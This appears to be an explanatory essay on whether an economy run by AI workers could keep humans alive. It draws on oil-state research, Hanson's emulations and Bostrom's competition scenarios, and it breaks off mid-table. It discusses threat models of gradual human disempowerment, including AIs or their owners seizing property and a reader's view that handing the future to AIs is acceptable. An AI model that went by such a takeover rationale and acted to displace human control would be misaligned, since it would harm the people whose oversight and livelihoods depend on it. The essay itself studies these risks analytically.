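# When Wealth No Longer Comes from People: Whether the Surplus of an AI Economy Could Keep Humans Alive

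## What does it mean for wealth to come apart from the value of those who create it?

Every economy in recorded history has depended on human work. People farmed the land, ran the machines and kept the accounts, and a large part of what they produced went back to them as food, shelter and wages. If artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do all of that work, an economy could grow very large while humans earn nothing by working. Its AI workers might have lives of little moral importance, or no lives at all in any sense that matters. Economists have studied what would happen to wages and owners' income in such a world, and philosophers have asked whether a rich world would be worth anything if nobody in it could enjoy the riches. Both lines of research bear on the practical question of whether such an economy could keep humans alive with the output left over after its own upkeep.

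### Three meanings of "value"

Writers on this subject use "value" to mean three different things. Economists usually mean what something sells for. When Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, predicts that the value of labour will fall as machines accumulate, he means the price of an hour's work. Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of economic output, adds up prices of this kind.

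Moral value is how much a being's life matters for its own sake, apart from what the being produces or wants. A newborn child has moral value and a power station does not, even though only the power station produces anything. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) uses consciousness as the test. He observes that most people care about companies and states only as far as these serve someone who can feel, and see nothing wrong in erasing a piece of computer code. He also holds that it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon. On that view, some AIs may have moral value while others have none.

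"Values" can also mean goals, the things an agent tries to bring about. The economist Robin Hanson uses the word this way when he writes about the evolution of "values" in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994). A footnote there defines them as preferences, desires and moral convictions. An agent's goals are separate from its moral value. An AI could pursue exactly the goals its makers hoped for and have no experiences, so that switching it off would lose nothing that matters for its own sake. Another AI could have a rich inner life and goals that leave no room for humans. A person's life also matters as much as before when their work no longer earns money, though the loss of income is serious.

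### How work kept people alive

Until now, economic output has come from people, whose lives have moral value. A landowner who wanted a harvest needed labourers, and labourers had to eat, so part of every harvest went to feeding them, whatever the landowner thought of them. Modern economies work in a similar way at a higher standard of living. Korinek's summary of his own research, NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes labour as both the main bottleneck in production and most people's main source of income. Labour provides that income because production stalls without workers, so employers have to pay them.

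The economy's need for workers never guaranteed people much. Korinek notes that before the Industrial Revolution, when population had grown to fill the available land, the marginal human was "dispensable" from a purely economic point of view. The economy needed a workforce, but it could spare almost any one worker. People who could not work lived on their relatives' earnings, on charity or, much later, on taxes, all of which came from the output of people who did work.

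Two separate things could end this: machines could take over the work, so that humans stop earning, and the machines' existence could have no moral value. If only the first happened, and the machines were conscious and lived well, wealth would still sustain lives that matter, though not human ones. Some people find that acceptable. In a discussion of the essay *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one reader argues that AIs may deserve control of the future just as human children do, and that a peaceful, gradual handover need not be a bad outcome. Another asks whether this is just surrendering in advance to whoever takes over. The disagreement depends largely on whether AIs have moral value, which economics cannot settle.

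If both happened together, production could continue without serving anyone. *Ascended Economy?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to obtain steel. They sell to each other, and no human needs to be involved. Such an economy could arise without anyone planning it. In the same essay, a battery company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, then its staff with robots, then its chief executive with a program that runs businesses, and each replacement is a good decision for a profit-seeking firm. Bostrom describes a possible end point as a society of great wealth and technical power with "nobody there to benefit from it". He leaves open whether competition really pushes in that direction.

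### The economics in brief

Full automation is the state in which machines can do every job at least as well and as cheaply as people. Cost matters because a machine that can do a surgeon's work, but only at ten times a surgeon's pay, would not replace the surgeon. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a similar idea. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can substitute for human workers in all tasks, including physical work and jobs that do not exist yet.

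Some of the workers in such an economy might once have been people. An upload, also called an emulation or "em", is a person's mind running as software. Bostrom describes a procedure in which technicians freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices. Software then rebuilds a map of the neurons and their connections, and a large enough computer runs the result. Nobody has yet uploaded a human brain. Hanson compares the process to moving a program to a new kind of computer without understanding how the program works. Uploading might let humans survive without food or farmland, but uploads might also be competitors, since anyone who can run an upload can copy it, and the copy needs no training.

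The running cost of a worker is the cost of what keeps that worker going for a period, such as food and shelter for a human or energy and hardware for an AI. Human running costs can't fall below what the body needs to survive, while those of AI are falling fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million of the most capable AI agents at the same time. The estimate of falling costs is based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so it covers only certain kinds of thinking. The cost of a robot that can fix a roof may change very differently.

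Suppose an island can easily add workers but has a fixed area of farmland, and *N* workers produce 100 × √*N* units of food a year. The square root represents crowding: each additional worker adds less than the one before, about 50/√*N* units. In a competitive labour market, that is also roughly the wage. If a human needs 5 units a year to live, the population can grow until one more worker adds only 5 units, which happens at 100 workers. Output is then 1,000 units, of which workers receive 500 in wages and landowners receive the other 500.

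The number of workers has grown until the last one earns only the running cost. Economists call this a Malthusian equilibrium, after Thomas Malthus, the English political economist who argued that population growth would push wages back down whenever they rose. The land is a fixed factor, an input that investment cannot increase. The landowners' 500 units are rent in the economic sense, the income an owner of a fixed factor receives because that factor is scarce.

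Now suppose machines arrive on the island that do the same work at a running cost of 1 unit instead of 5. Adding machines is profitable until one more produces only 1 unit, at which point there are 2,500 of them. Output has risen to 5,000 units, of which 2,500 go to the machines' upkeep and 2,500 to the landowners. A human who looks for work on the island would earn 1 unit, a fifth of what they need to stay alive. Yet the surplus, meaning the output left once the workers and machines have what they need to keep running and to replace themselves, is five times what it was, enough to feed 500 people.

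The island's numbers are invented, and the example makes people's prospects look too good in one respect. The island has only one good, so food cannot become more expensive relative to other goods. In a real economy, data centres and farms could compete for the same land and energy. Korinek thinks food, housing and energy could become more expensive relative to computers and robots, even as the economy as a whole grows richer. A surplus that looks ample when measured in computing power may then buy less food than expected.

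In a competitive equilibrium, competition leaves no firm earning more than its costs, but those costs include payments to owners, who can live on them even when firms make no profit. A farming company that ran the whole island would take in 5,000 units, spend 2,500 on machines, pay its landlord 2,500 for the lease, and report no profit. Whether a human could live on the surplus therefore depends on who owns the land.

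What the human owns also matters, because not everything expensive today is a fixed factor. An advanced Nvidia chip cost around $60,000 when Korinek was writing, partly because few factories could make one, and he is certain that the same computing power will cost much less within a few years. Investment will gradually reduce that scarcity. The supply of land, energy and raw materials is harder to increase, and he suggests that matter, or the equivalent energy, may be the last input to stay scarce.

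### Two ways to be outcompeted

Saying that AIs will "outcompete" humans can mean two things. Bostrom draws the distinction for eudaemonic agents, his term for agents that are conscious and spend part of their resources on things worth having for their own sake, such as friendship, art or play. Their rivals are fitness-maximizers, which put everything into growing, copying themselves or gaining resources. The fitness-maximizers might gradually obtain what the eudaemonic agents own until the eudaemonic agents run out of resources and die out, as usually happens when one species displaces another. Alternatively, the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, and lose only in that their shares of the population and wealth keep shrinking.

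A group can grow richer while its share of the economy shrinks. If it owns half of an economy of 100 units, it has 50. If the economy grows to 100,000 units and the group's share drops to 1 percent, it has 1,000, twenty times as much as before. Hanson had such a future in mind when he told readers who would not want to be copied in large numbers to get used to the thought of "a rich but marginalized lineage". The economist Pascual Restrepo finds a similar pattern for wages. In his model (Restrepo 2025), pay settles at the cost of the computing power that could reproduce a person's work, while labour's share of GDP falls towards zero because the growth comes from ever more computing. Whether anyone could live on that wage depends on how cheap the computing has become.

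Bostrom takes little comfort from survival with a dwindling share. He doubts that eudaemonic agents could keep stronger competitors from taking their property in the long run. Even if they could, he would call the result a disaster, because the fitness-maximizers would have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. He does allow that agents without moral value could be beneficial on balance if they enlarged the total so much that eudaemonic agents ended up with more in absolute terms, and robots that own property and feel nothing might in theory do this.

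The share matters for how good the future will be overall, because no worthwhile life is using the resources that fitness-maximizers hold. Keeping humans alive requires only an amount. Eight billion people need a certain quantity of food, warmth and shelter, whether that comes to a tenth of world output or a billionth. But the share also affects survival indirectly, because those who own nearly everything can outbid everyone else for land and energy, and they may be able to rewrite the rules about who owns what.

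The hopeful answer is that there will be ample wealth. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to live. They still expect most people to become far better off, because wages are only one kind of income and in a vastly richer world even a small holding of capital should pay for a comfortable life. The three write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in this conclusion, but others without that stake have reached similar ones. Hanson argued three decades earlier that people with diversified investments could stop working and keep getting richer. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to a later book by Bostrom, the book makes a similar forecast for a world with strong property rights, in which capital earns all the income, its owners become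 very wealthy, and people who own none depend on charity or redistribution. Guive Assadi, interviewed in episode *48* of the podcast AXRP (2026), goes further and supposes that humans do no work at all and live entirely on income from their property, because AIs would hesitate to seize it for fear of damaging capital markets in general.

The pessimistic answer is that competition and insecure property take even the small share. Bostrom points out that powerful agents can rob weaker ones by influencing governments to pass laws in their favour, as well as by staging a coup. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that owners can lose out even in complete peace. Europe's landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power, but became a minor player within one or two centuries because the new wealth came from factories and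 railways that others built. Readers of the essay objected that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that those heirs are a small remnant of a class that once made up perhaps one percent of Europe's population. Both sides agree that the aristocracy lost its share, but disagree about how many of its descendants kept enough to live on.

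## Why have the producers of wealth until now been people?

Employers had to keep workers alive because they could not get labour without the person who did it. Wind, water and animals supplied power, but a task that called for speech, judgement or a skilled hand needed a person. A farmer who wanted ten hours of reaping had to rely on someone who also slept, fell ill and grew old, and who had spent years as a child eating more than they produced. The reaper could also slack off or leave, so the farmer had to offer a reason to work.

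None of this explains why many workers came to live far above subsistence over the past two centuries. That has more to do with how hard it became to find enough workers.

### How labour became scarce

Korinek divides economic history by which input was in short supply. For the Malthusian Age, before the Industrial Revolution, he writes output as

Y = A F(T, L)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, T is land, L is labour, and F is whatever rule turns land and labour into goods. Technology barely improved and the land was fixed, but people could multiply, and they did so until they reached the Malthusian equilibrium. Land was the most valuable input, far more valuable relative to the others than it is today. For the Industrial Age the formula becomes

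Y = A F(K, L)

where K is capital, such as machines and buildings. Firms can always build more capital, and technology keeps improving. Labour now grows so slowly that economists usually treat its quantity as given. Korinek puts the growth of output in advanced countries since the Industrial Revolution at about 20-fold (presumably per person, since populations grew too), and wages rose in parallel.

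The two formulas look similar but differ in whether the number of workers grows enough to cancel the wage gain from each improvement. On the island in the earlier example, 100 workers produced 1,000 units of food and earned 5 units each, just enough to live on. Suppose better ploughs double what any given number of workers can produce. Output rises to 2,000 units and the wage to 10. If the islanders respond by raising more children, the population grows until the wage is back at 5, which happens at 400 workers and an output of 4,000. The island then produces four times as much food as it did originally, but its workers are as poor as before. If the population instead stays at 100, the wage stays at 10, and the next doubling of productivity raises it to 20.

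High wages have therefore depended on the fact that people in industrial countries did not use their higher incomes to raise ever more workers, though this was not inevitable. Even if they had wanted to, they could have done so only slowly, because a worker takes nearly two decades to raise. A factory that could produce workers in a day would remove that limit.

Scarcity also gave workers bargaining power. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on how AI could change the incentives of states and companies, argues that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those organisations' hold on power through elections or revolt. A government that lives on taxes gains from schools, roads and fair courts, which make its citizens more productive. A technology company does its programmers' laundry because a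 rival might otherwise hire them. The essays also draw on the historian Ian Morris, who argues that industrial states came to need an educated workforce, wealthy consumers and enough freedom for their scientists to work. This account leaves out conscience, which moved many of the people who campaigned against slavery and child labour, but it does suggest why governments with very different ideals all built schools.

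### Slaves and horses

A worker can be scarce and still receive almost nothing. Planters in the Americas paid high prices for enslaved people, who grew valuable sugar, cotton and tobacco, but the money went to the sellers. The enslaved received food, clothing and shelter, because an owner who withheld these lost both the labour and the purchase price. On the island with better ploughs and 100 workers, a free worker earns 10 units. An enslaved worker would produce as much but receive 5, and the owner would keep the rest. The free worker gets more because they can leave for a better offer.

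Even workers' upkeep was secure only to the extent that they were hard to replace. In the sugar colonies of the Caribbean, deaths outnumbered births for long periods while slave ships kept bringing new captives. Slavery denied the producers of wealth its benefits about as completely as law and violence could, yet slaveholders still had to keep enough people alive to do the work.

Horses lost that protection as well. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, Csorba (1959), an economist at the US Department of Agriculture, reported that the number of horses and mules fell 87 percent, from almost 26 million in 1920 to fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. The decline sped up, from 44 percent in the two decades to 1940 to about 46 percent in the 1940s and more than 57 percent in the next eight years. Tractors were faster and cheaper to run. A 1943 study in the South found that for certain jobs they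 cut operating expenses per acre by up to half compared with mules. The use of horses and mules persisted most in parts of the South where labour was cheap and farmers with a few acres of cotton or tobacco couldn't afford a tractor.

Comparative advantage guarantees that two parties with different abilities can gain by trading, but the terms can keep getting worse for one side. Korinek uses the horse to show why this guarantee may not be enough to protect human workers, though some economists expect it to be. The tractor left horses as strong in 1950 as in 1920, and there was always some work a horse did less badly than other work. But once a horse's work is worth less than its hay, its owner has no business reason to feed it. According to Csorba, slaughterhouses turned about 40 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms between 1948 and 1958 into animal food, mostly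 for cats and dogs.

The comparison with people is imperfect because horses owned nothing and could not vote, and their owners decided whether they bred. A person whose work has become worthless may still have savings, a pension or a family. Horses also did not disappear entirely. In 1956 about 15 percent of the horses and mules on farms did no farm work or were used only for riding, and Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* dates the low point of the American equine population to the 1970s, with a slow recovery since. Animals can outlast their usefulness if someone with an income wants to keep them. People would be safer than horses only if they had claims on output that did not depend on someone else wanting to support them.

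### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already have an income that depends little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets its income mainly from a natural resource, usually oil, instead of from taxes. Its rulers can neglect the people or buy them off. The theory that this makes government worse is called the political resource curse. Researchers have argued about it for decades, partly because the quality of a country's government can also affect how much oil it produces. A badly run country may pump more oil because it has no other industry, while a well-run one attracts more investors to look for it.

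One influential study, by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, followed countries from 1800 to 2006 and found no sign of a resource curse. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate, 1.74 and 1.67 percent a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.70 percent for countries without oil, 1.56 percent for those with it, and 0.74 percent for the larger producers. The gap also appeared in regressions that compared each country with itself over time and removed trends common to all countries.

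Andersen and Ross suggest why the oil curse begins around 1980. They point out that foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. By one estimate they cite, the government share of profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. On this explanation, oil does political harm only once the money reaches the rulers. They admit that they cannot prove this without better data on nationalisation. The effect is also modest, since within the authoritarian oil producers, oil income accounts for perhaps 4.5 percent of the variation in democracy scores.

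Other researchers have looked for differences in oil wealth that politics could not have caused. Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, used the timing and size of oil discoveries. A find of 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, left a country's democracy level almost 20 percentage points below trend after three decades. Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, compared countries by their sedimentary basins, areas where the earth's crust has sunk and filled with sediment. Oil forms only in these basins, and governments have no control over how many their countries have. He found that more oil production between 1966 and 2008 led to less democracy, more corruption and lower tax revenue as a share of GDP, but also to higher GDP, without significant harm to the rest of the economy.

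Cassidy's combination of results matters most for an AI economy, because the country grows richer while its government becomes less answerable to its people. The damage to democracy was worst where rulers had faced few checks in 1950–1965, and those same countries gained the most GDP. The design has a weakness, because countries with the right geology also tended to have large Muslim populations in 1950. Allowing for this shrinks the estimated harm to institutions but does not remove it. Some scholars suspect that the apparently worldwide curse is specific to the Middle East.

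If oil money frees a government from depending on its citizens, losing that money should make it depend on them again. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries from ten years before their peak in oil production to twenty years after. Democracy scores matched the group's average before the peak and rose after it. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 countries had become more democratic, and after fifteen years scores were about 9 percentage points higher relative to the trend. For countries that peaked after 1980, the rise was about 13 points. Over the same period, government revenue fell and protests increased, as the theory predicts. But losing revenue from any source weakens a government, so the result does not show that rulers became more attentive because they needed taxpayers.

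### What oil states do for their people

Democracy scores do not measure welfare, which differs enormously among oil states. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s and later had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the oil money, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same period.

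Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers provided welfare out of fear. An organised movement wanted to overthrow them, and they used welfare to reduce its support. To test this explanation beyond Oman, Eibl and Hertog compared oil states that had faced such threats with others that had not. In the fifteen years after a threat appeared, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, although the evidence on primary schools was mixed. Separatist movements had no such effect, presumably because welfare is unlikely to win over a region that wants to leave. Threats also did not lead to the same generosity in countries without oil, whose rulers had less to give.

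Institutions that existed before the money arrived can do the same job more reliably. Brazil offers an unusually clean test, because royalties from offshore wells are divided among coastal towns by a fixed formula, based on geography, population and oil prices, that local politicians cannot influence. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) studied 939 municipalities over four elections, using local tax collection in 2000 to measure how well each local government worked. A large increase in royalties (one standard deviation) raised the mayor's chance of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points where tax collection was weak, but made no detectable difference where it was strong. The weaker municipalities spent more on administration and public jobs as the money came in. *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?* (Caselli and Michaels,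 2013) found that oil-rich Brazilian municipalities reported higher spending on public services, but that services and household incomes improved by less than the spending implied, if at all.

Norway is the best-known success. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it put the proceeds into a public fund that *The Intelligence Curse* valued in 2025 at more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Guyana, a newer oil producer, may turn out to be another exception. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

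### Would AI income act like oil income?

*The Intelligence Curse* takes its name from this research. It argues that a few companies and states will control advanced AI because it needs enormous investment. Once AI can do people's jobs, the argument goes, those companies and states will earn their income from it and get no return on spending that makes people more productive, so they will stop that spending. Drago and Laine accept the common reply that parents will always want human teachers, but answer that wanting a teacher does not pay for a school, and that a state with no use for educated workers has little reason to fund one. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that the series absorbed, stresses that the worry is not only inequality between rich and poor people but also that society as a whole would have less reason to care about humans.

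According to the series, AI would be worse than oil in several respects. Oil runs out, so even a lazy government has some reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving. An oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army, and AI could replace them too. Revolt, which seems to have worked in Oman, would be much harder against a government with automated surveillance and cheap armed drones.

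Even so, the oil evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the argument needs, because most of it concerns whether dictatorships become democracies. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect of oil income on countries that are already democratic, which would include the United States and most of Europe. The harm also depends on who collects the money. Oil did little political damage while private companies kept the profits, and private companies are building most advanced AI. Unlike an oil field, an AI model can be imitated by rivals. If the companies compete hard enough, much of the gain will go to their customers through lower prices, and the lasting rents will go to whoever owns the scarce chips, energy and land.

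The analogy with oil states is also too optimistic, because no oil state has ever stopped needing its people altogether. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, and most of the rest comes from an economy in which Norwegians work. Oil states sell to foreign customers who mostly earned their money by working, and they can hire foreigners or buy goods that foreigners made. If machines did all the work everywhere, there would be no outside economy of workers. Norway shows that a good government can share a windfall while it still needs its citizens' work, which is easier than sharing everything once it doesn't.

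In late 2026 the world is still well short of that point. AI has gone furthest in computer work, especially programming, while people still do most physical work and most households still live on wages. Employers also have not handed over all the work that machines can do. Korinek expects delays even after machines can match people at everything, because companies need time to build and install them, much practical knowledge is not written down, customers distrust them, and the law requires judges and company directors to be human. He expects those barriers to wear away. Demand for human carers, athletes and clergy may last longer, because customers want a person in those roles. Public finances are another measure of how far the change has gone. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and *The Intelligence Curse* proposes watching for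 that share to approach the 30 to 75 percent that Norway and Saudi Arabia draw from oil.

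## Could competition favour agents whose lives are worth little?

Employers choosing among artificial minds may compare what each costs to run and have no business reason to ask what it feels, just as farmers did when choosing between a mule and a tractor. Bostrom worried in 2004 that such choices, repeated over many rounds of copying, could remove everything that makes a mind's existence worthwhile and leave only its productivity. He raised this as a possibility, not a prediction, to challenge the belief that evolution will keep producing good things because it once produced consciousness and culture. He saw no strong reason for or against expecting this outcome.

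### Outsourcing the mind

Bostrom's first scenario begins with people who upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers then learn to isolate single abilities in an uploaded brain, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them with parts of other uploaded minds. A module that follows a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so most modules come to follow one. An upload that needs its accounts done rents an arithmetic module instead of maintaining its own. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and an executive module that reads its goals and manages its affairs. Each step saves money, so uploads that prefer to do their own thinking pay more for the same work and lose ground to those that rent modules.

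After enough of these steps, there may be nobody left doing the outsourcing. The result would be like a company that still makes decisions and owns property after its last employee has gone.

This could happen only if mental abilities work well outside the mind they came from. Bostrom concedes that they might not, because an arithmetic module might need tailoring to one particular language module, and both to one particular executive. The cheapest working combination could then be about the size of a human mind. He refers to economists' work on why firms exist. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm does a job itself when finding, bargaining with and checking an outside supplier would cost more. The same reasoning would apply to a mind. Biological brains have to do nearly everything themselves because they cannot copy a skill at will or send each other large amounts of information. Software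 has neither limit, and Bostrom suspects that its most efficient arrangement would look nothing like a person.

Efficient outsourcing would not necessarily end consciousness either. If consciousness comes with any system that combines information well enough to run a business, a network of modules might also be conscious, in some alien way. If it depends on a feature of human brains that does no useful work, or that cheaper machinery can replace, competition could remove it. Nobody knows which is right, and the scenario leads to a world without consciousness only if the second is.

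### Conscious workers who do nothing but work

In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but lose the things they enjoy, such as humour, love, games, art, friendship and sport. People enjoy these because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but nothing guarantees that this enjoyment will stay useful. The most successful worker of the future might do nonstop, drab, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

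Such pressure seems remote in rich countries, where slow population growth has kept wages far above subsistence. Bostrom sees no such restraint on uploads, whose numbers could double within days. Even if only a few wanted many copies of themselves, the population would keep growing because the copies would want the same. Average income would then fall until it barely covered running costs. Settling space would not help for long, because even an expansion at the speed of light adds resources at a rate that grows only with the square of time, while copying is exponential.

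Once wages have fallen that far, an hour of leisure takes as much hardware as an hour of work and earns nothing. A worker with no other income can then rest only if resting raises its output enough to cover the cost of that hardware.

Play might also survive as proof of quality. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a signal that weak birds cannot fake, because only a healthy bird has the resources to carry one. If art and humour work the same way, competitive minds might keep them. Bostrom cannot rule this out, but he doubts it. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads reproduce by copying. Advanced minds may also have more efficient ways to prove what they can do. An auditor could inspect an upload directly, much as a bank looks at an applicant's statements and not at their watch. Signals that use up resources may also be worth nothing in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs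 in the American Northwest, for example, competed for prestige by destroying vast amounts of property. The auditing objection seems the strongest because it applies to almost any signal. An employer could also test an upload by running a trial copy for an hour.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom returned to the extreme case, a society full of economic miracles in which nobody is conscious, and called it "a Disneyland with no children". Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes the passage in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) and is more certain than Bostrom. He argues that if minds can edit themselves and each other while competing at subsistence, they will remove whatever does not directly raise output, including love, family and art. He offers only one hope, in a part of the essay he calls crackpottery. Countless unconscious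 agents, obeying economic laws as strict as those of physics, might form patterns that copy themselves, evolve and one day think, as life arose from chemistry.

### Would emulated workers have good lives?

Hanson expects something much more familiar, at least at first. Uploads, which he calls ems, would inherit their desires from human brains. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that they would therefore have mostly the same range of desires as humans, even where those desires no longer serve a purpose. He also denies that poor ems would be miserable. In *The Age of Em*, his book about such an economy, he argues that ems on subsistence wages need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or hard physical labour. Most jobs would be at least modestly challenging, because simpler machines would do the rest, and poverty would hurt less where almost everyone is poor.

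Hanson rightly notes that subsistence would be different for an em than it was for a farm labourer in 1700, who had too little food and a cold house. An em needs computing time, and a virtual room with a view of the sea may cost hardly more to run than one with a view of a wall. Free time would still be scarce. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes Hanson's figures from research on mental fatigue. A working mind loses about 0.1 percent of its performance per minute and a resting one recovers about 1 percent per minute, so roughly a tenth of the working day should go to breaks. On these figures, some rest makes workers more productive, so competition would preserve it.

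But copying offers ways around the need for rest, and Alexander's review describes several from the book. If a surgeon's operations do not depend on remembering yesterday's, the hospital could save her mind after one good night's sleep, run a copy until it tires, delete it and start another. A company could let one em go on holiday every day, make a thousand copies each morning, and delete them after 24 hours of work. Each copy would remember a life of constant holidays, yet 99.9 percent of the company's ems would be working at any moment. Hanson noted in a discussion on Econlib (2016) that in many jobs workers keep learning about their customers, tools and suppliers. An employer who deletes them every evening loses that knowledge. Ems in such jobs would therefore have continuous lives, though ems like the surgeon might not.

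Alexander mainly fears that employers would edit ems' minds. Stimulants already help people concentrate, and an engineer could produce the same effect in one region of an em's brain without harming a body. An employer who also controlled the em's reward centre could make it want only to do its current task. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such ems and an economy with nobody in it.

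Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive. Breaks help people work, letting their minds wander helps them notice hidden problems, and workers who focus only on their tasks often lose out to those who build relationships. He argued that human faculties exist because they helped earlier humans compete, so adapting them makes more sense than discarding them. He also accused Alexander of seeing worth only in leisure, although the people society most admires, including Alexander, tend to be workaholics.

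The reply is persuasive for the first ems, which engineers would barely know how to modify. It is weaker for the long run, and Hanson says he offers no assurances about that. One of his readers points out that a modified em that did the same work with 10 percent less computing power could take over a whole industry. Its inventors would grow rich, so many people would look for such changes.

Bryan Caplan, an economist who reviewed Hanson's book for Econlib, thinks employers could get most of the traits they want without editing anyone, by choosing which few humans to copy. He sees no reason why they would not pick humble workaholics with little personal life. He also asks why they would not threaten ems with pain. Hanson observes that employers today hardly ever use pain, and infers that it motivates skilled workers poorly. Caplan answers that employers avoid it because free workers would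 quit. Where workers could not quit, as in Stalin's Soviet Union, he says fear worked well enough to make even nuclear scientists work.

An em's quality of life may therefore depend on the ability to leave, which also separated free workers from enslaved ones. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, another instalment of the reading guide to Bostrom's book, one participant insists that having a low wage is nothing like being a slave, since most people in history were poor and few of them lived as slaves do. That is true, but the labour market might not supply the protection an em's freedom would need. Another notes that some people would agree to be copied with hardly any assurance about what would happen to the copy, because they would not regard it as themselves. The original's consent would then do little to protect the copy, who would be bound by the contract.

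### Losing what matters in one step or in many

Peter McCluskey discusses the fear that our successors might not be conscious in "Ems evolve", a 2017 essay on his blog Bayesian Investor. He uses X for whatever makes a life matter, whether consciousness, happiness or fun, and considers two ways our successors could lose it.

If a mind loses X in a single, recognisable step, people who care about X can refuse to take that step or let others take it. McCluskey suspects that many would not bother. He compares them to people who feared that cameras would steal their souls but lost interest once cameras proved useful. He takes such inconsistency as evidence that X was not very important to them. He worries more about an X that is real but hard to measure, such as satisfaction with life. Farming or industry may have lowered it permanently, and nobody at the time could have organised the world to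 prevent that.

The gradual case troubles McCluskey more. Suppose a person can give up one millionth of the features they care about and double the amount of all the rest. Anyone would accept, but after enough such bargains nothing of the person remains. This is roughly Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, and McCluskey agrees that the incentives lead in a bad direction. He takes comfort in the fact that the final step is again a single, recognisable loss, which selfish people have little reason to accept, though by then there might be very little left to save.

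He is less worried about endless work, because he thinks designers could make minds that enjoy it. But the instructions that let a mind value fun take up some storage, and he sees a danger that even this tiny disadvantage would add up over many generations. If minds without those instructions multiplied just 0.1 percent faster per generation, they would outnumber the others by about 22,000 to one after 10,000 generations, starting from equal numbers. How fast this happens, and whether minds with other goals can keep pace, depend on what they spend and how patiently they invest.

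McCluskey also points out that unconscious workers are harmless as long as their owners control them, since they would be machines whose output the owners could enjoy. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”*, similarly distinguishes labour, the goals that direct it and the things those goals are about. Parents hire a security guard because they care about their children, and the guard protects the children whether or not he cares about them too. In the same way, an economy could run on minds that feel nothing and still serve conscious people. Bostrom's empty Disneyland would come about only if the conscious owners also disappeared or lost control.

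### Could competition produce kindness?

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge challenges the assumption that severe competition destroys everything good. Millidge points to plankton, which live in a nearly uniform ocean and compete about as hard as anything can, yet no single super-plankton has displaced the others. Energy spent on one ability is not available for another, new species create openings for further species, and when one type becomes very common, others benefit from specialising against it.

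Millidge argues that our ancestors also competed at the edge of subsistence, and that this competition made humans capable of loving their friends. Groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection, which holds allies together, and anger, which drives people to punish cheats. Cultures later refined these drives into ideas such as honour, duty and justice. Since the advantages of cooperation are not specific to humans, he thinks a society of AIs might develop something similar.

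A simple game shows how cooperation can pay even for selfish agents. Suppose two traders each earn 3 per round when both are honest and 1 when both cheat. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns 5 that round, but the partner never trusts them again. If the chance of another round is always *p*, honesty earns 3/(1 − *p*) in total and cheating earns 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Honesty pays when *p* is at least one half, meaning the traders are at least as likely to meet again as not.

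The result depends on the rules of the game, and Millidge acknowledges how much his argument depends on similar conditions. He names six and considers how AIs might differ from humans on each.

| Condition for human-like kindness | How AIs might differ |
|---|---|
| Agents have roughly equal power, so a coalition can restrain any one of them | Gaps in ability could become so large that the strongest has no need of allies |
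| Both sides can gain from dealing with each other | AIs fixed on a single goal, such as paperclips or staplers, would have less to trade |
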